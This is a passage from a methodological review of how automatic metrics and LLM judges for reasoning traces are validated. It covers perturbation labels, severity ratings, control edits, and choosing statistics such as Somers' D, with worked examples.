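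This conflict is not very rare. Four of the 14 operators (duplication, definitional redundancy, irrelevant elaboration and random hyphenation) leave every original inference intact. Suppose these four are mild, the other ten are serious, and all succeed equally often. A one-edit trace then contains a serious edit with probability 10/14, and a two-edit trace contains only mild edits with probability 6/91. In about 5% of comparisons between a one-edit and a two-edit trace, the label would rank a trace with two mild flaws below a trace with one serious flaw.

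The exact figure of 0.1 doesn't affect the published results, because Nandi and colleagues assess metrics only on how they order the traces, and any label that falls as *p* rises would give the same order. That order assumes that more edits always make a trace worse. But a hyphen edit hardly matters once a trace has drawn an unsupported conclusion, and edits can even cancel out, for instance if underspecification deletes the phrase that antonym insertion has just falsified. If two traces have equal labels, they aren't compared, so a metric's score doesn't improve when it rates the one with a hyphen edit above the one with an unsupported conclusion.

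The labels also don't account for the original quality of each trace. ROSCOE's perturbations start from reference solutions, which are mostly sound. MarODE's start from the output of fairly small open models, and an untouched trace is labeled 1.0 however poor it is. Because each trace appears at only one level of damage, the test compares different traces, and a bad original can easily be worse than a good one with two edits. This adds noise that probably lowers the measured performance of every metric, including MarODE.

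Gharsallah and colleagues avoid much of this problem by making several versions of the same text. They study factual answers rather than reasoning traces, but the design would work for both. A language model first paraphrases a correct answer. A parser picks out its facts, the model ranks them by importance, and the program divides them into four groups. The model then falsifies one group at a time. Each version keeps the previous errors and adds new ones, so there is little doubt that later versions contain more false statements.

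Even so, a response with more false statements may answer the question just as well. In one of their examples, the question is from whom the United States won its independence. The mildest version changes the date of the Declaration of Independence from July 4 to August 5, and the next changes the year from 1776 to 1781. Only the most heavily damaged version replaces British rule with Spanish rule, so the three milder versions still answer the question correctly.

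Researchers can also have people judge the severity of each edit. Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026), in *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, did this for multiple-choice questions, with a scale that runs from 0 to 3:

- **0:** the meaning stays the same, or the change is too slight to interfere with the reasoning.
- **1:** the change might interfere, but no answer option loses its support.
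- **2:** an option loses much or all of its support, or the reasoning turns against it, without clearly favouring another listed option.
- **3:** support clearly moves from one listed option to another.

One annotator rated the severity of 96 edited traces and 96 edited questions, and a second independently rated some of each. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.86 for questions and 0.65 for traces, and they disagreed mostly over levels 1 and 2. Severity is therefore harder to judge in traces, but people can still judge it fairly consistently.

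An alternative that takes little compute is to measure how far the edit moves the text in an embedding space. Le and colleagues tried this with the same embedding model that MarODE uses, and the distances had almost no relation to the human ratings of edited traces (a Spearman correlation of −0.09). An LLM judge given the question, the original trace and the rating guide had a correlation of 0.88. One of their examples shows why the distances can mislead. An edit calls bacon a vegetable instead of meat, which changes the meaning a lot but doesn't affect the argument in the context of the question.

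Le and colleagues then had the judge rate the single-step edits in the dataset by Tutek and colleagues. In every part of the dataset, more than half of the edited traces were at level 0 or 1, and for most of the models that wrote the original traces, fewer than 10% were at level 3. A validation that used these traces without severity labels would count a metric as wrong for treating many trivial edits as trivial.

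However, this scale measures an edit's effect on the answer. In the egg problem, "3 × 12 = 38" still leads to five boxes, so the edit would get a low rating even though the multiplication is wrong. That suits Le and colleagues, who wanted to know when a model should change its answer, and it would suit a metric of utility. For a metric of validity, raters would need to rate how bad the inference is.

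### Checking the edits

The most basic check is whether an edit made a correct step wrong. For FaithformBench, Cornish and colleagues gave three language models the original and altered versions of all 12,784 steps and told them to work out the truth for themselves. On average, the models judged 97.8% of the altered steps false, so about 280 edits failed the check. GPT-5.2, one of the judges, had also written the edits, which could have made it lenient, but it was the strictest of the three.

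Four people then checked a sample of 219 edits and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 210. In seven of the nine disagreements, GPT-5.2 had rejected an edit that the person accepted, and in the other two it had accepted an edit that the person rejected, so the true failure rate may well be below 2.2%. Cornish and colleagues also recalculated their main results without the rejected edits, and no value changed by more than 0.01. The check was thorough and took little human effort, since people read fewer than 2% of the edits.

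It covers only whether a claim is false, though, which is a poor guide to how severe the mistake is. In the work by Le and colleagues, a language model also wrote deliberate mistakes, and most of them barely affected the argument.

Gharsallah and colleagues checked whether their edits matched the intended severity. A human expert wrote a paraphrase and four damaged versions for each of 20 questions, and the program did the same. For each level, two evaluators saw the human and machine versions side by side, without knowing which was which, and chose the one that fitted the level better. They could also accept or reject both. The researchers report that 85% of the 100 pairs were ties and conclude that the program is no worse than the expert.

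The sample is small, with one expert's writing, two evaluators and 20 questions. The definition of a tie is also generous. Excluding the harmless paraphrases, 66 of the remaining 80 pairs count as ties, but both evaluators accepted both versions in only 32 of them. In the other 34, one evaluator accepted both versions and the other preferred one. The evaluators gave the same verdict on 41 of the 80 pairs, compared with about 36 expected by chance, for a kappa of 0.113.

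When the evaluators had a preference, they slightly favoured the machine's edits, so there is no sign here that these are worse than the expert's. But with so little agreement, the comparison can't establish much about severity. The evaluators also had no instructions for edits that miss the core of an answer, as in the independence example. They judged how well each version fitted its level, not whether it looked tampered with. Researchers could test that by showing people a mix of perturbed and naturally flawed traces and asking them to pick out the artificial errors.

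### Harmless edits as a control

Harmless edits expose a metric whose score drops after any change. In the egg solution, researchers could write "12 × 3" for "3 × 12", reword step 4, or swap steps 1 and 2. The best controls closely resemble the damaging edits. Changing "17 is odd" to "13 is odd" fails as a perturbation, but it would be a good control for edits that alter one number, if nothing else in the trace depends on the 17.

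Harmless edits can also raise a score. Gharsallah and colleagues cite evidence that two specialised fact-checking models give higher scores after the addition of sentences with no content, such as "the document discusses". They list the lack of harmless edits as a control in their test as a limitation.

Neither ROSCOE's rules nor MarODE's operators include a deliberate control, meaning an edit that should leave the score unchanged. Adding stray hyphens could plausibly serve as one, but MarODE treats it as damage and lowers the label by 0.1. Nandi and colleagues write that a good metric should be insensitive to superficial changes, yet a metric that ignores the hyphens loses credit whenever they are all that separates two otherwise equal traces.

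Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of FOL Closeness Metrics with Human Judgement*, included a control and reported results for each operator separately. They tested metrics that compare a formula in first-order logic with a correct reference. In this formal notation, "all eels are fish" becomes ∀x(Eel(x) → Fish(x)). BLEU counts shared sequences of words or symbols, logical equivalence compares truth values, BERTScore compares embeddings, and Smatch++ compares the formulas as graphs. An unedited formula scores 1.00 on every metric. The table gives the average scores after each edit to 102 formulas.

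| Edit | Formulas it applies to | Score should | BLEU | Logical equivalence | BERTScore | Smatch++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange "all" and "some" | 70% | fall | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Add or remove "not" | 99% | fall | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.37 |
| Exchange "and" and "or" | 59% | fall | 0.88 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Exchange "or" and "either … or" | 32% | fall | 0.95 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
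| Remove all operators and join the parts with "or" | 98% | fall | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| Replace names with letters | 100% | fall | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Rewrite "not P" as "NotP" | 22% | stay the same | 0.94 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The control in the last row changes only how a negation is written, but it lowers BLEU more than exchanging "all" and "some", which changes the meaning. The difference is probably larger when measured per affected formula. Thatikonda and colleagues attribute the small drops in the last row to the few formulas affected, which suggests that the averages include unchanged formulas. If so, rewriting the negation lowered BLEU by about 0.27 per affected formula (0.06 divided by 0.22, the share of formulas affected), while exchanging "all" and "some" lowered it by only 0.06.

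BERTScore gives a perfect 1.00 on the control, but it also gives 1.00 after three of the damaging edits. It would look like the best of the four metrics if they were tested only on the control. Its scores also agreed best with the rankings of three human annotators, who ranked model-written formulas by similarity to the reference, although the annotators agreed only weakly with one another.

Controls, the edits meant to be harmless, also need checking. A reader understands "NotP" as "not P", but a theorem prover treats it as a new term with no stated connection to P, so the drop in logical equivalence is defensible. Whether this edit is harmless depends on who or what will use the formula.

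Results for each operator are just as informative for reasoning traces. Golovneva and colleagues found that, without a reference solution, their metrics could not consistently detect a removed step across datasets, though at least one metric detected each of the other kinds of planted error. Missing steps were also the most common natural error in their expert ratings.

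## Choosing and computing the validation statistic

A validation produces labels, which come from experts or from the record of edits, and the metric's scores. Researchers then compute a statistic that summarises how well the scores match the labels. The choice of statistic matters because common ones give values from 0.39 to 0.84 on the same eight traces.

Suppose that researchers perturb correct solutions to four problems, and that a metric gives the two versions of each solution these scores:

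| Problem | Perturbed version | Intact version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

### Correlations and pair counts

Pearson's correlation measures how closely the data follow a straight line. If *x* is the label (0 for perturbed, 1 for intact), *y* is the score, and x̄ and ȳ are their means, then

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²)

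This gives 0.59 for the example. Pearson's correlation suits labels for which the size of a difference is meaningful, such as the share of wrong steps in a trace. It suits MarODE's labels less well, because there is no evidence that a fifth edit does as much harm as the first. Pearson's correlation is also sensitive to outliers. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) gives an example in which one extreme point raises the correlation of a noisy metric to 0.99.

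Spearman's correlation is Pearson's correlation computed on ranks, with tied values each given the average of their ranks. Here it is 0.60. It depends only on the order of the scores, so a metric whose scores all fall between 0.90 and 0.91 can still have a high correlation.

Several other statistics count pairs of traces. The eight traces form 28 pairs, and in 12 of these both traces have the same label. The other 16 pairs each contain a perturbed trace and an intact one. The metric orders 13 of them correctly, by giving the intact trace the higher score. It orders 2 wrongly, because the perturbed version of problem 4 outscores the intact versions of problems 1 and 2. The traces in the last pair tie at 0.5.

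Let *C* be the number of pairs in the correct order and *W* the number in the wrong order. Let *N* be the total number of pairs (28), *N*ₗ the number whose labels differ (16), and *N*ₛ the number whose scores differ (27). Let *T* be the number of pairs with different labels but equal scores (1). Three of the statistics in the table need a cutoff, and here a trace counts as accepted if it scores above 0.55.

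| Statistic | Formula | Value | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r | As above | 0.59 | Any relationship that is not a straight line |
| Spearman's ρ | r computed on ranks | 0.60 | Distances between scores |
| Kendall's tau-a | (C − W) / N | 0.39 | Distances, and whether a tie is in the labels or the scores |
| Kendall's tau-b | (C − W) / √(Nₗ · Nₛ) | 0.53 | Distances, and pairs tied in both columns |
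| Somers' D | (C − W) / Nₗ | 0.69 | Distances, and all pairs with equal labels |
| AUC | (C + T/2) / Nₗ | 0.84 | The same as Somers' D |
| Accuracy | Correct verdicts / traces | 0.75 | Distance from the cutoff, and success by chance |
| Cohen's kappa | (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e) | 0.50 | Distance from the cutoff |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 1 − observed / expected disagreement | 0.53 | Distance from the cutoff |

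AUC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of intact traces accepted against the share of perturbed traces accepted as the cutoff moves from the highest score to the lowest. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen intact trace outscores a randomly chosen perturbed one, with a tie counted as half. AUC requires a yes-or-no label. For such labels, it carries the same information as Somers' D, since D = 2 · AUC − 1, but Somers' D also works for graded labels, such as expert ratings from 1 to 5.

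Unlike the other correlations, Somers' D changes if the two columns swap places. The function for it in the Python library SciPy treats the first column as the independent variable, so the labels have to go first. With the scores first, the function would divide by 27 instead of 16 and return 0.41 for the example instead of 0.69.

### Agreement at a cutoff

Accuracy is the fraction of traces that the metric classifies correctly at a given cutoff. A cutoff of 0.55 classifies six of the eight traces correctly and misclassifies the intact trace scored 0.5 and the perturbed trace scored 0.7. But accuracy is easy to inflate when one label is much more common than the other. If only 5% of traces are perturbed, a program that accepts every trace is right 95% of the time.

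Chance-corrected statistics address this problem. Cohen's kappa has the same formula as Fleiss' kappa, but *P*_o is the accuracy, and *P*_e comes from the separate proportions of the labels and the verdicts. The program that accepts everything has *P*_o = *P*_e = 0.95, so its kappa is 0. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance similarly but also adjusts for small samples, which is why it differs slightly from kappa in the example. Its version for ordered ratings counts confusing a 1 with a 2 as a smaller disagreement than confusing a 1 with a 4.

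Statisticians designed kappa and Krippendorff's alpha to check whether human raters are consistent, and using them to validate a metric stretches their assumptions. *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that Krippendorff's alpha assumes interchangeable raters, whereas a validation judges the metric against the experts. Both statistics correct for chance agreement, but a metric's mistakes tend to be systematic, which these statistics are not designed to detect. Kappa is still useful for a metric that gives yes-or-no verdicts, but researchers should report it with the counts of each kind of mistake. A metric that misses half the bad traces can have the same kappa as one that rejects many good ones, and the two would cause different problems in use.

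Results at a cutoff may also not carry over to new datasets, even when a metric orders traces well. Golovneva and colleagues found that many scores cleanly separated perturbed from intact traces within a dataset, but that their values shifted between datasets. For one score, a cutoff of about 0.95 would detect repeated steps in EntailmentBank, but it would flag almost every trace in EQASC, a set of common-sense explanations, including the intact ones. Somers' D, computed separately on each dataset, would not reveal this shift.

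### Why ROSCOE uses Somers' D

Golovneva and colleagues chose Somers' D over Kendall's tau and tau-b because of ties in the labels. A yes-or-no label splits the traces into two groups, and every pair within a group is tied, so it has no correct order for a metric to match.

These ties put a ceiling on tau-b. Take a perfect metric that gives every trace a different score and ranks every intact trace above every perturbed one. Then C = Nₗ, W = 0 and Nₛ = N, so tau-b is Nₗ / √(Nₗ · N), or √(Nₗ / N). If a share *p* of a large set of traces is perturbed, the share of pairs whose labels differ is 2p(1 − p), and the ceiling is

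√(2p(1 − p))

This ceiling is 0.71 when half the traces are perturbed and 0.31 when 5% are. It is slightly higher in small samples, at 0.76 for the eight traces above. For natural errors the ceiling can be even lower. Only 2 of the 210 DROP traces in ROSCOE's expert ratings contain wrong arithmetic, so a metric that detected both perfectly could reach a tau-b of only 0.14, which readers could easily mistake for failure.

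Somers' D removes the problem by leaving pairs with equal labels out of the denominator. Golovneva and colleagues define it as D = τ(X, Y) / τ(X, X), where *X* is the label and *Y* the score. Here τ has to be tau-a, since tau-b of a column with itself is always 1. In the example, τ(X, X) is 16/28, or 0.57, so D is 0.39 / 0.57, which is 0.69 again. A perfect metric gets 1 however rare the errors are, so values from datasets with different error rates can be compared.

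Tau-b disadvantages metrics that draw finer distinctions than the label does, because only a metric that gives all intact traces one score and all perturbed traces another can reach a tau-b of 1.

### What ties in the scores cost

Somers' D has the opposite bias. Ties in the metric's own scores count in the denominator but not in the numerator, so they pull D towards zero. This puts an LLM judge that can give only a few different scores at a disadvantage.

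Suppose the judge in the example had to round its scores to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The perturbed traces would then get 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75, and the intact ones would get 0.5, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Of the 16 pairs, 9 would be in the correct order, 2 in the wrong order and 5 tied. D would fall from 0.69 to 0.44, although the judge would put no more pairs in the wrong order than before.

Whether this penalty is fair depends on how people will use the scores. A tie doesn't help someone who has to pick the better of two traces. They would have to toss a coin, and D treats the tie as a coin toss. But the penalty is misleading as a measure of what the judge can detect. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports that 67% of pairs of responses to the same prompt received identical scores from a judge. In 3,662 of the tied pairs, a reference score favoured one response.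 When the judge compared the two responses directly, it chose one in 97.9% of these pairs and was right in 78.5%. The judge could often tell the responses apart, but its scores were too coarse to record the difference.

This matters for the LLM judge that Nandi and colleagues used as a baseline for MarODE. Their prompt describes five levels, from 0.00 ("critically flawed") to 1.00 ("outstanding"). They ask for a score with two decimals, so the judge could answer 0.83, but a model given five labelled levels will probably often repeat those five values. They report a D of 0.00000 for the judge on the expert ratings for ProofWriter.

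Rounding cannot explain that figure. The 150 ProofWriter traces form 11,175 pairs, so having even one more correct pair than wrong pairs would give a D of at least 0.00009, which would show at five decimals. If the figure is right, the numbers of correct and wrong pairs must be equal. A judge that gave every trace the same score would produce no correct or wrong pairs, so D would be exactly zero.

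A judge that always gives the same score would not produce a zero in SciPy, though. In a 2023 copy of SciPy's `_hypotests.py`, the function returns "not a number" when either column has only one distinct value. Golovneva and colleagues used SciPy, but Nandi and colleagues do not name their software. They may have used a different implementation or replaced missing values with zeros. The judge may also have given a few different scores, and the correct and wrong pairs happened to balance.

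Other results suggest that the judge's scores had many ties. Its D was 0.003 on GSM8K and 0.004 on StrategyQA, whereas random scores without ties would typically give a D about 0.05 away from zero with 150 traces. In a separate comparison of traces written with one, two and four examples in the prompt, the judge's median change in score was exactly zero every time. The most likely explanation is therefore that the judge gave all or nearly all traces the same score. Counting the distinct scores in its output would confirm this or rule it out. Until someone does so, the zero is poor evidence that LLM judges cannot assess these proofs. The judge was also a small model, with 7 billion parameters.

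### Giving credit for correct ties

Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, (C − W) / (C + W), drops tied pairs altogether and is 0.73 in the example. A metric could therefore get a high gamma by giving equal scores to both items in any pair it might get wrong. University of Virginia Library's *Understanding Somers' D* warns that gamma tends to exaggerate the strength of an association for this kind of reason.

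Deutsch and colleagues faced the same difficulty in machine translation, where researchers have long used variants of Kendall's tau to test metrics. One variant, which an annual competition for translation metrics used from 2014 to 2016, is algebraically the same as Somers' D. Deutsch and colleagues object that it gives metrics no credit for correctly scoring two translations as equally good. In their example, experts find 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2 errors in six translations. One metric gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, so it gets only one of the 15 pairs wrong. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so it gets six pairs wrong, all of which the experts consider equal. Somers' D is 0.78 for the first metric and a perfect 1.00 for the second.

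They propose to count the share of all pairs that the metric either orders correctly or correctly ties:

acc_eq = (C + pairs tied in both columns) / N

This gives 0.93 and 0.60 for the two metrics. But many metrics almost never give two texts exactly the same score, so they would get no credit for ties. Deutsch and colleagues therefore add *tie calibration*, which tries every possible threshold ε, treats scores that differ by less than ε as tied, and keeps the threshold with the highest acc_eq.

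The choice of statistic changed the ranking of real metrics. On English-to-German translations, a GPT-4 judge with many tied scores ranked first of 18 by tau-b, 15th by a variant that counts every tie in the scores as a mistake, and sixth by calibrated acc_eq. Values of acc_eq should be compared with a baseline. The best metric reached 0.605, but a dummy metric that tied every pair reached 0.534 because more than half the pairs were tied in the experts' scores.

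The thresholds also may not transfer to new data. For one metric, a threshold chosen on the previous year's English-to-German data changed the result by only about 2%, but the threshold transferred badly for Chinese-to-English, probably because ties made up 23% of the pairs in one year and 41% in the next. Deutsch and colleagues argue that fitting the threshold on the test data is still fair, since every metric has the same advantage.

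Later researchers have used the method outside translation. *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?* (2024) adopted it because human ratings tied in about 56% of pairs, GPT-4's ratings tied about as often, and BERTScore's tied much less often. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) instead chooses the threshold that makes the metric tie as often as the human judges do. This procedure uses only the number of human ties, not which pairs tied, so it has less room to inflate the metric's score.

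For reasoning traces, acc_eq makes sense when equal labels mean equal quality, as they may when careful experts give two traces a 4. Perturbation labels do not record severity, so Somers' D is a better choice for them than acc_eq. In the eight-trace example, calibration would treat all scores up to 0.3 apart as tied and raise acc_eq from 0.46 to 0.57, mostly by giving credit for tied labels that do not indicate equal quality. Researchers who use Somers' D to compare a coarse judge with a continuous metric should also report how many pairs each one scores as tied.

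### Reading a value of Somers' D

Somers' D is easier to understand when converted to the share of pairs that the metric orders correctly, which is (1 + D) / 2 if the scores have no ties. A D of 0.29 therefore means that the metric orders about 64.5% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for coin tosses. If there are ties, the formula counts half of the tied pairs as correct. In the eight-trace example, 81% of pairs are correct, 13% are wrong and 6% are tied, so the formula gives 81% + 3% = 84%.

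On the perturbation test, MarODE's D ranged from 0.24 to 0.29 across traces from five models, which corresponds to ranking 62% to 65% of pairs correctly. The LLM judge's D of 0.03 to 0.04 corresponds to about 52%. ROSCOE's semantic-similarity scores reached a D of 0.955, or about 98%, on EntailmentBank with ROSCOE's own perturbations.

These shares depend on how hard the pairs are. An untouched trace and one with six edits should be easy to tell apart, while traces with three and four edits may hardly differ. If MarODE's seven damage levels are equally common, slightly over half of the pairs that count towards D are only one or two edits apart, and fewer than 5% pair an untouched trace with one that has six edits. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that close pairs dominate pairwise agreement even though mistakes on them do little harm to an overall ranking. They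 recommend reporting results by gap size. A D of 0.29 could come from a metric that gets nearly all the distant pairs right and guesses on the rest, or from one that is slightly better than chance everywhere. Only the first would be useful for finding badly damaged traces.

*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) proposes a statistic based on the differences between paired scores, not only their order. To test the statistic, the paper includes "sentinel" metrics that receive only part of the input they need, such as the source text without the translation. A sound statistic should rank these metrics low. Researchers could test a statistic for reasoning evaluators the same way, by including a scorer that receives the problem but not the reasoning trace.

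### Comparing within problems

In the example, the intact version of each problem scores higher than its own perturbed version, so computing D separately for each problem and averaging the results gives a perfect 1.00 instead of 0.69. All the metric's mistakes come from comparisons between problems, because it generally scores problem 4 higher than problem 1.

Both figures are correct. The average within problems is relevant when choosing among several solutions to one problem, while the pooled figure is relevant when removing the worst traces from a mixed collection.

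Averaging within problems can favor metrics that produce many ties. If a metric gives all the versions of a problem the same score, software may return "not a number", and researchers often leave that problem out of the average. Deutsch and colleagues showed that a metric can therefore get a higher average by giving tied scores on the hard cases. In their data, one metric with many ties had a higher average tau-b than another (0.281 to 0.270), but its average covered 773 source texts and the other's covered 1,133. On the same 773 texts, the other metric's average was higher (0.296 to 0.281). With Somers' D, if the labels differ but the scores do not, D is 0 and the problem stays in the average. If all the labels are equal, there is nothing to order, and researchers should drop the problem for every metric.

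### A confidence interval from whole problems

The usual 95% confidence interval is D ± 1.96 standard errors, as in *A Clear Difference* (2026). In a University of Virginia Library example that uses survey answers from 96 people, a D of 0.14 has an interval from −0.01 to 0.29. The formula assumes that the rows of data are independent, which may well be true of the 96 people but is not true of two versions of one solution, because they share a problem, wording and length.

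Researchers can allow for this by resampling whole problems, a form of the bootstrap:

1. Draw problems at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original data. Some problems will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Include every version of each drawn problem, with its label and score. A problem drawn twice goes in twice.
3. Compute D for this new dataset.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the interval.

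With four problems there are only 256 equally likely draws, so the interval can be computed exactly, and it runs from 0.50 to 1.00. Resampling the perturbed and intact traces separately gives a wider interval, from 0.00 to 1.00, because it breaks up the pairs. A problem whose perturbed version scores unusually high tends to have a high-scoring intact version too, and the two effects partly cancel when both versions stay together. Both intervals are too wide to be of much use, and a real validation needs far more than four problems.

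Ignoring the grouping can also make an interval too narrow. Suppose the researchers made ten perturbed and ten intact versions of each solution, and the metric gave nearly the same score to all ten versions of each kind. Resampling single traces would treat all 80 as independent and cut the standard error by about two thirds, although the data would still cover only four problems. The standard error would stay almost the same if the researchers resampled whole problems instead.

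Researchers should draw political claims when resampling the data from MarODE's perturbation test, because each model wrote three traces about every claim. Nandi and colleagues assigned the levels of damage to traces at random, which should limit the effect of this grouping, but they report significance tests without confidence intervals. To compare two metrics, researchers should compute D for both on each resampled dataset and take the percentiles of the difference. This accounts for both metrics having scored the same traces, and it can reveal a consistent advantage even when their separate intervals overlap.

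## How a correlation can mislead

A confidence interval accounts for chance in the sample of problems, but not for how researchers selected or combined their results, or for a comparison with the wrong thing. A correlation can therefore be correctly calculated, have a narrow interval and still give a false impression of the metric.

### Reporting only the highest value

Golovneva and colleagues compared ROSCOE's scores with expert ratings by computing Somers' D for every combination of score and error type. Their summary table gives only the highest significant value for each group of scores on each dataset. On DROP that value is 0.824, which measures how well one score, based on how similar the steps are to one another, detects one kind of error, redundant information. A reader could easily mistake it for ROSCOE's general agreement with the experts.

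The summary has 30 values for the scores based on embeddings. The detailed results in the appendix show that 24 of them come from redundancy, four from missing steps and two from hallucination. Yet the experts found redundancy in only 9% of all traces and missing steps in 41%. The table compares the highest value on each dataset with the highest significant values for missing steps and for the experts' rating of overall quality.

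| Dataset | Highest D | Error type behind it | Traces with that error | Highest D, missing steps | Highest D, overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 0.82 | Redundancy | 25 of 210 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| GSM8K | 0.64 | Redundancy | 13 of 200 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| e-SNLI | 0.80 | Hallucination | 4 of 151 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| CosmosQA | 0.66 | Redundancy | 15 of 195 | None | 0.18 |
| SemEval | 0.54 | Redundancy | 19 of 209 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

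Even the values in the last two columns are optimistic, because each is the best result among 23 scores. A single ROSCOE score chosen in advance would usually do worse.

Taking the maximum also removes evidence that a score tends to give higher scores to traces with errors. A positive D here means that traces with the error tend to get lower scores. One ROSCOE score has a D of 0.500 for factual errors on DROP, the only value given for it in the appendix's overview of individual scores. The same score has a D of −0.581 for redundancy, so it tends to give redundant traces higher scores.

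The planted errors gave a more extreme example on EQASC. ROSCOE's two repetition scores had a correlation of 1.000 with repeated steps and −1.000 with removed steps, so every trace with a step removed scored higher than every intact one. This is probably because the explanations are very short. If a two-step explanation loses one step, there is no other step to compare the remaining one with.

### Rare errors

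Selection does the most harm when some errors are rare, because their correlations vary so much by chance. Suppose that *k* of *n* traces contain an error and that a metric scores all the traces at random, without ties. Let *U* be the number of correctly ordered pairs among the *k*(*n* − *k*) pairs of one trace with the error and one without. The standard result for rank sums is

Var(U) = k(n − k)(n + 1) / 12

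Since D = 2U / (k(n − k)) − 1, its variance is 4 / (k(n − k))² times that of *U*, which simplifies to

Var(D) = (n + 1) / (3k(n − k))

Repetition occurs in only 2 of the 210 DROP traces, so a completely random metric's correlation with it has a variance of 211 / (3 × 2 × 208) ≈ 0.169 and a standard error of about 0.41. The standard error is 0.12 for redundancy, which has 25 cases, and 0.08 for missing steps, which has 109. If the nine error types occurred independently, the highest of the random metric's nine correlations would exceed 0.38 about half the time.

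Golovneva and colleagues guard against this by omitting non-significant values, but the values they keep can overstate the true correlation. Only 4 of the 151 e-SNLI traces contain a hallucination, so the standard error is 0.29 and a value has to exceed roughly 0.58 to count as significant. A metric with a true D of 0.3 would either be omitted or be reported at about twice its true value. The reported 0.799 may well be exaggerated in this way, since the same score had a D of only 0.330 on the same traces with either of the other two embedding models.

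The filter can also discard a real result. SciPy's significance test uses a large-sample approximation, so with fewer than four cases no result can be significant, even if the metric separates the cases perfectly. For this reason, the summary omits a repetition score that had a D of 0.952 for repetition on DROP. Random scores would produce a D that far from zero, in either direction, only about 0.3% of the time. An exact test, which counts all the possible rankings, would have avoided the problem.

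Readers have reason to be suspicious of a caption that mentions a "maximum" or "best" value, and of any correlation for an error type reported without the number of cases. Researchers can avoid the problem by naming one main score and one main label before they see the results, and by publishing all the others with counts and intervals. To select the best of several scores, they can use half of the traces to choose it and report its D on the other half. Requiring a minimum number of cases also helps. Golovneva and colleagues require ten in one of their analyses, although ten cases among 200 traces still leave a standard error of about 0.19.

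### Noise in the expert ratings

Errors by the experts usually lower a metric's correlation. Suppose that each rating is the true quality of the trace plus a random error. The reliability *R* of the ratings is the share of their variance that comes from real differences in quality. If the metric always gives the same trace the same score, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √R

If the ratings have a reliability of 0.6, even a metric that measured quality perfectly would correlate with them at only √0.6 ≈ 0.77, an effect called attenuation. If the metric's own scores vary from run to run, as an LLM judge's may, the observed correlation is also multiplied by the square root of the metric's reliability, which lowers it further.

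Researchers can estimate *R* by having two equally good experts rate the same traces independently, because the correlation between their ratings equals *R*. If *R* is 0.6, the two experts have a correlation of 0.6 with each other, while a perfect metric has a correlation of √0.6 ≈ 0.77 with either of them. A metric that agrees with the experts only as well as they agree with each other is no more accurate than one expert. Its correlation with each expert is 0.6, so its correlation with true quality is 0.6 / √0.6 ≈ 0.77, the same as a single expert's.

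Averaging several experts' ratings raises the highest correlation a metric can reach. If each expert's ratings have reliability R, the average over *m* experts has reliability mR / (1 + (m − 1)R). With three experts and R = 0.6, the average has a reliability of 0.82, and a perfect metric could reach a correlation of 0.90 with it.

Researchers can also divide the observed correlation by √R to estimate the true one, but they should publish both figures. The correction assumes that the experts' errors are unrelated to the metric's. If the experts and the metric both give longer traces higher scores, this shared bias raises the observed correlation, and the correction magnifies the increase. The formula is exact only for Pearson's correlation. For Somers' D, researchers can more simply report how well one expert's ratings match another's ordering of the traces.

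Inconsistent expert ratings tend to weaken a correlation, which makes it hard to compare results between datasets. MarODE's D with expert ratings was 0.17 on EntailmentBank and 0.34 on ProofWriter. MarODE may be better at judging ProofWriter's formal deductions, or the experts may have agreed more about them. Nandi and colleagues would need to report the experts' agreement on each dataset to separate the two explanations.

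### When disagreement hides a judge's mistakes

Noisy ratings can also make a poor judge look as good as a person. Elangovan and colleagues showed this on MNLI, a set of sentence pairs that five people each labelled as entailment, contradiction or neither. An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 3, labelled each pair 20 times. They used Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement between the judge's most common label and the most common human label, and compared it with the alpha among the individual people.

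| Human agreement on the pair | Share of pairs | Alpha among people | Alpha between judge and majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Over all pairs, the judge seems to match or even slightly exceed human agreement only because of the pairs on which people disagreed. Where all five people gave the same label, the judge disagreed with them on 11% of pairs, and on 20% in SNLI, a similar dataset.

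Part of the explanation is that the two alphas measure different things. Every dissenting label lowers the alpha among people, but the judge is compared only with the majority label, which omits the dissent. Disagreement among people also makes a bad judge look better. If two people give different answers to a yes-or-no question, any third answer must match one of them. Suppose two people disagree on half of all items. Their agreement is 50%, and a judge that answers at random also agrees with each of them 50% of the time. Elangovan and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated random labels, which looked competitive when people disagreed on many items and fell far behind as the human labels became more consistent.

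Their remedy is to group the items by how much the raters agreed and report the result for each group (stratification). The same approach works for ratings from 1 to 5 if researchers group traces by the share of raters who chose the median rating.

The 1.00 among people in the unanimous group is guaranteed, because the group contains only items on which all five raters agreed. A sixth rater would probably disagree with them now and then. For a fair comparison, researchers could take the items on which four raters agree and check how often the fifth rater and the judge each match them.

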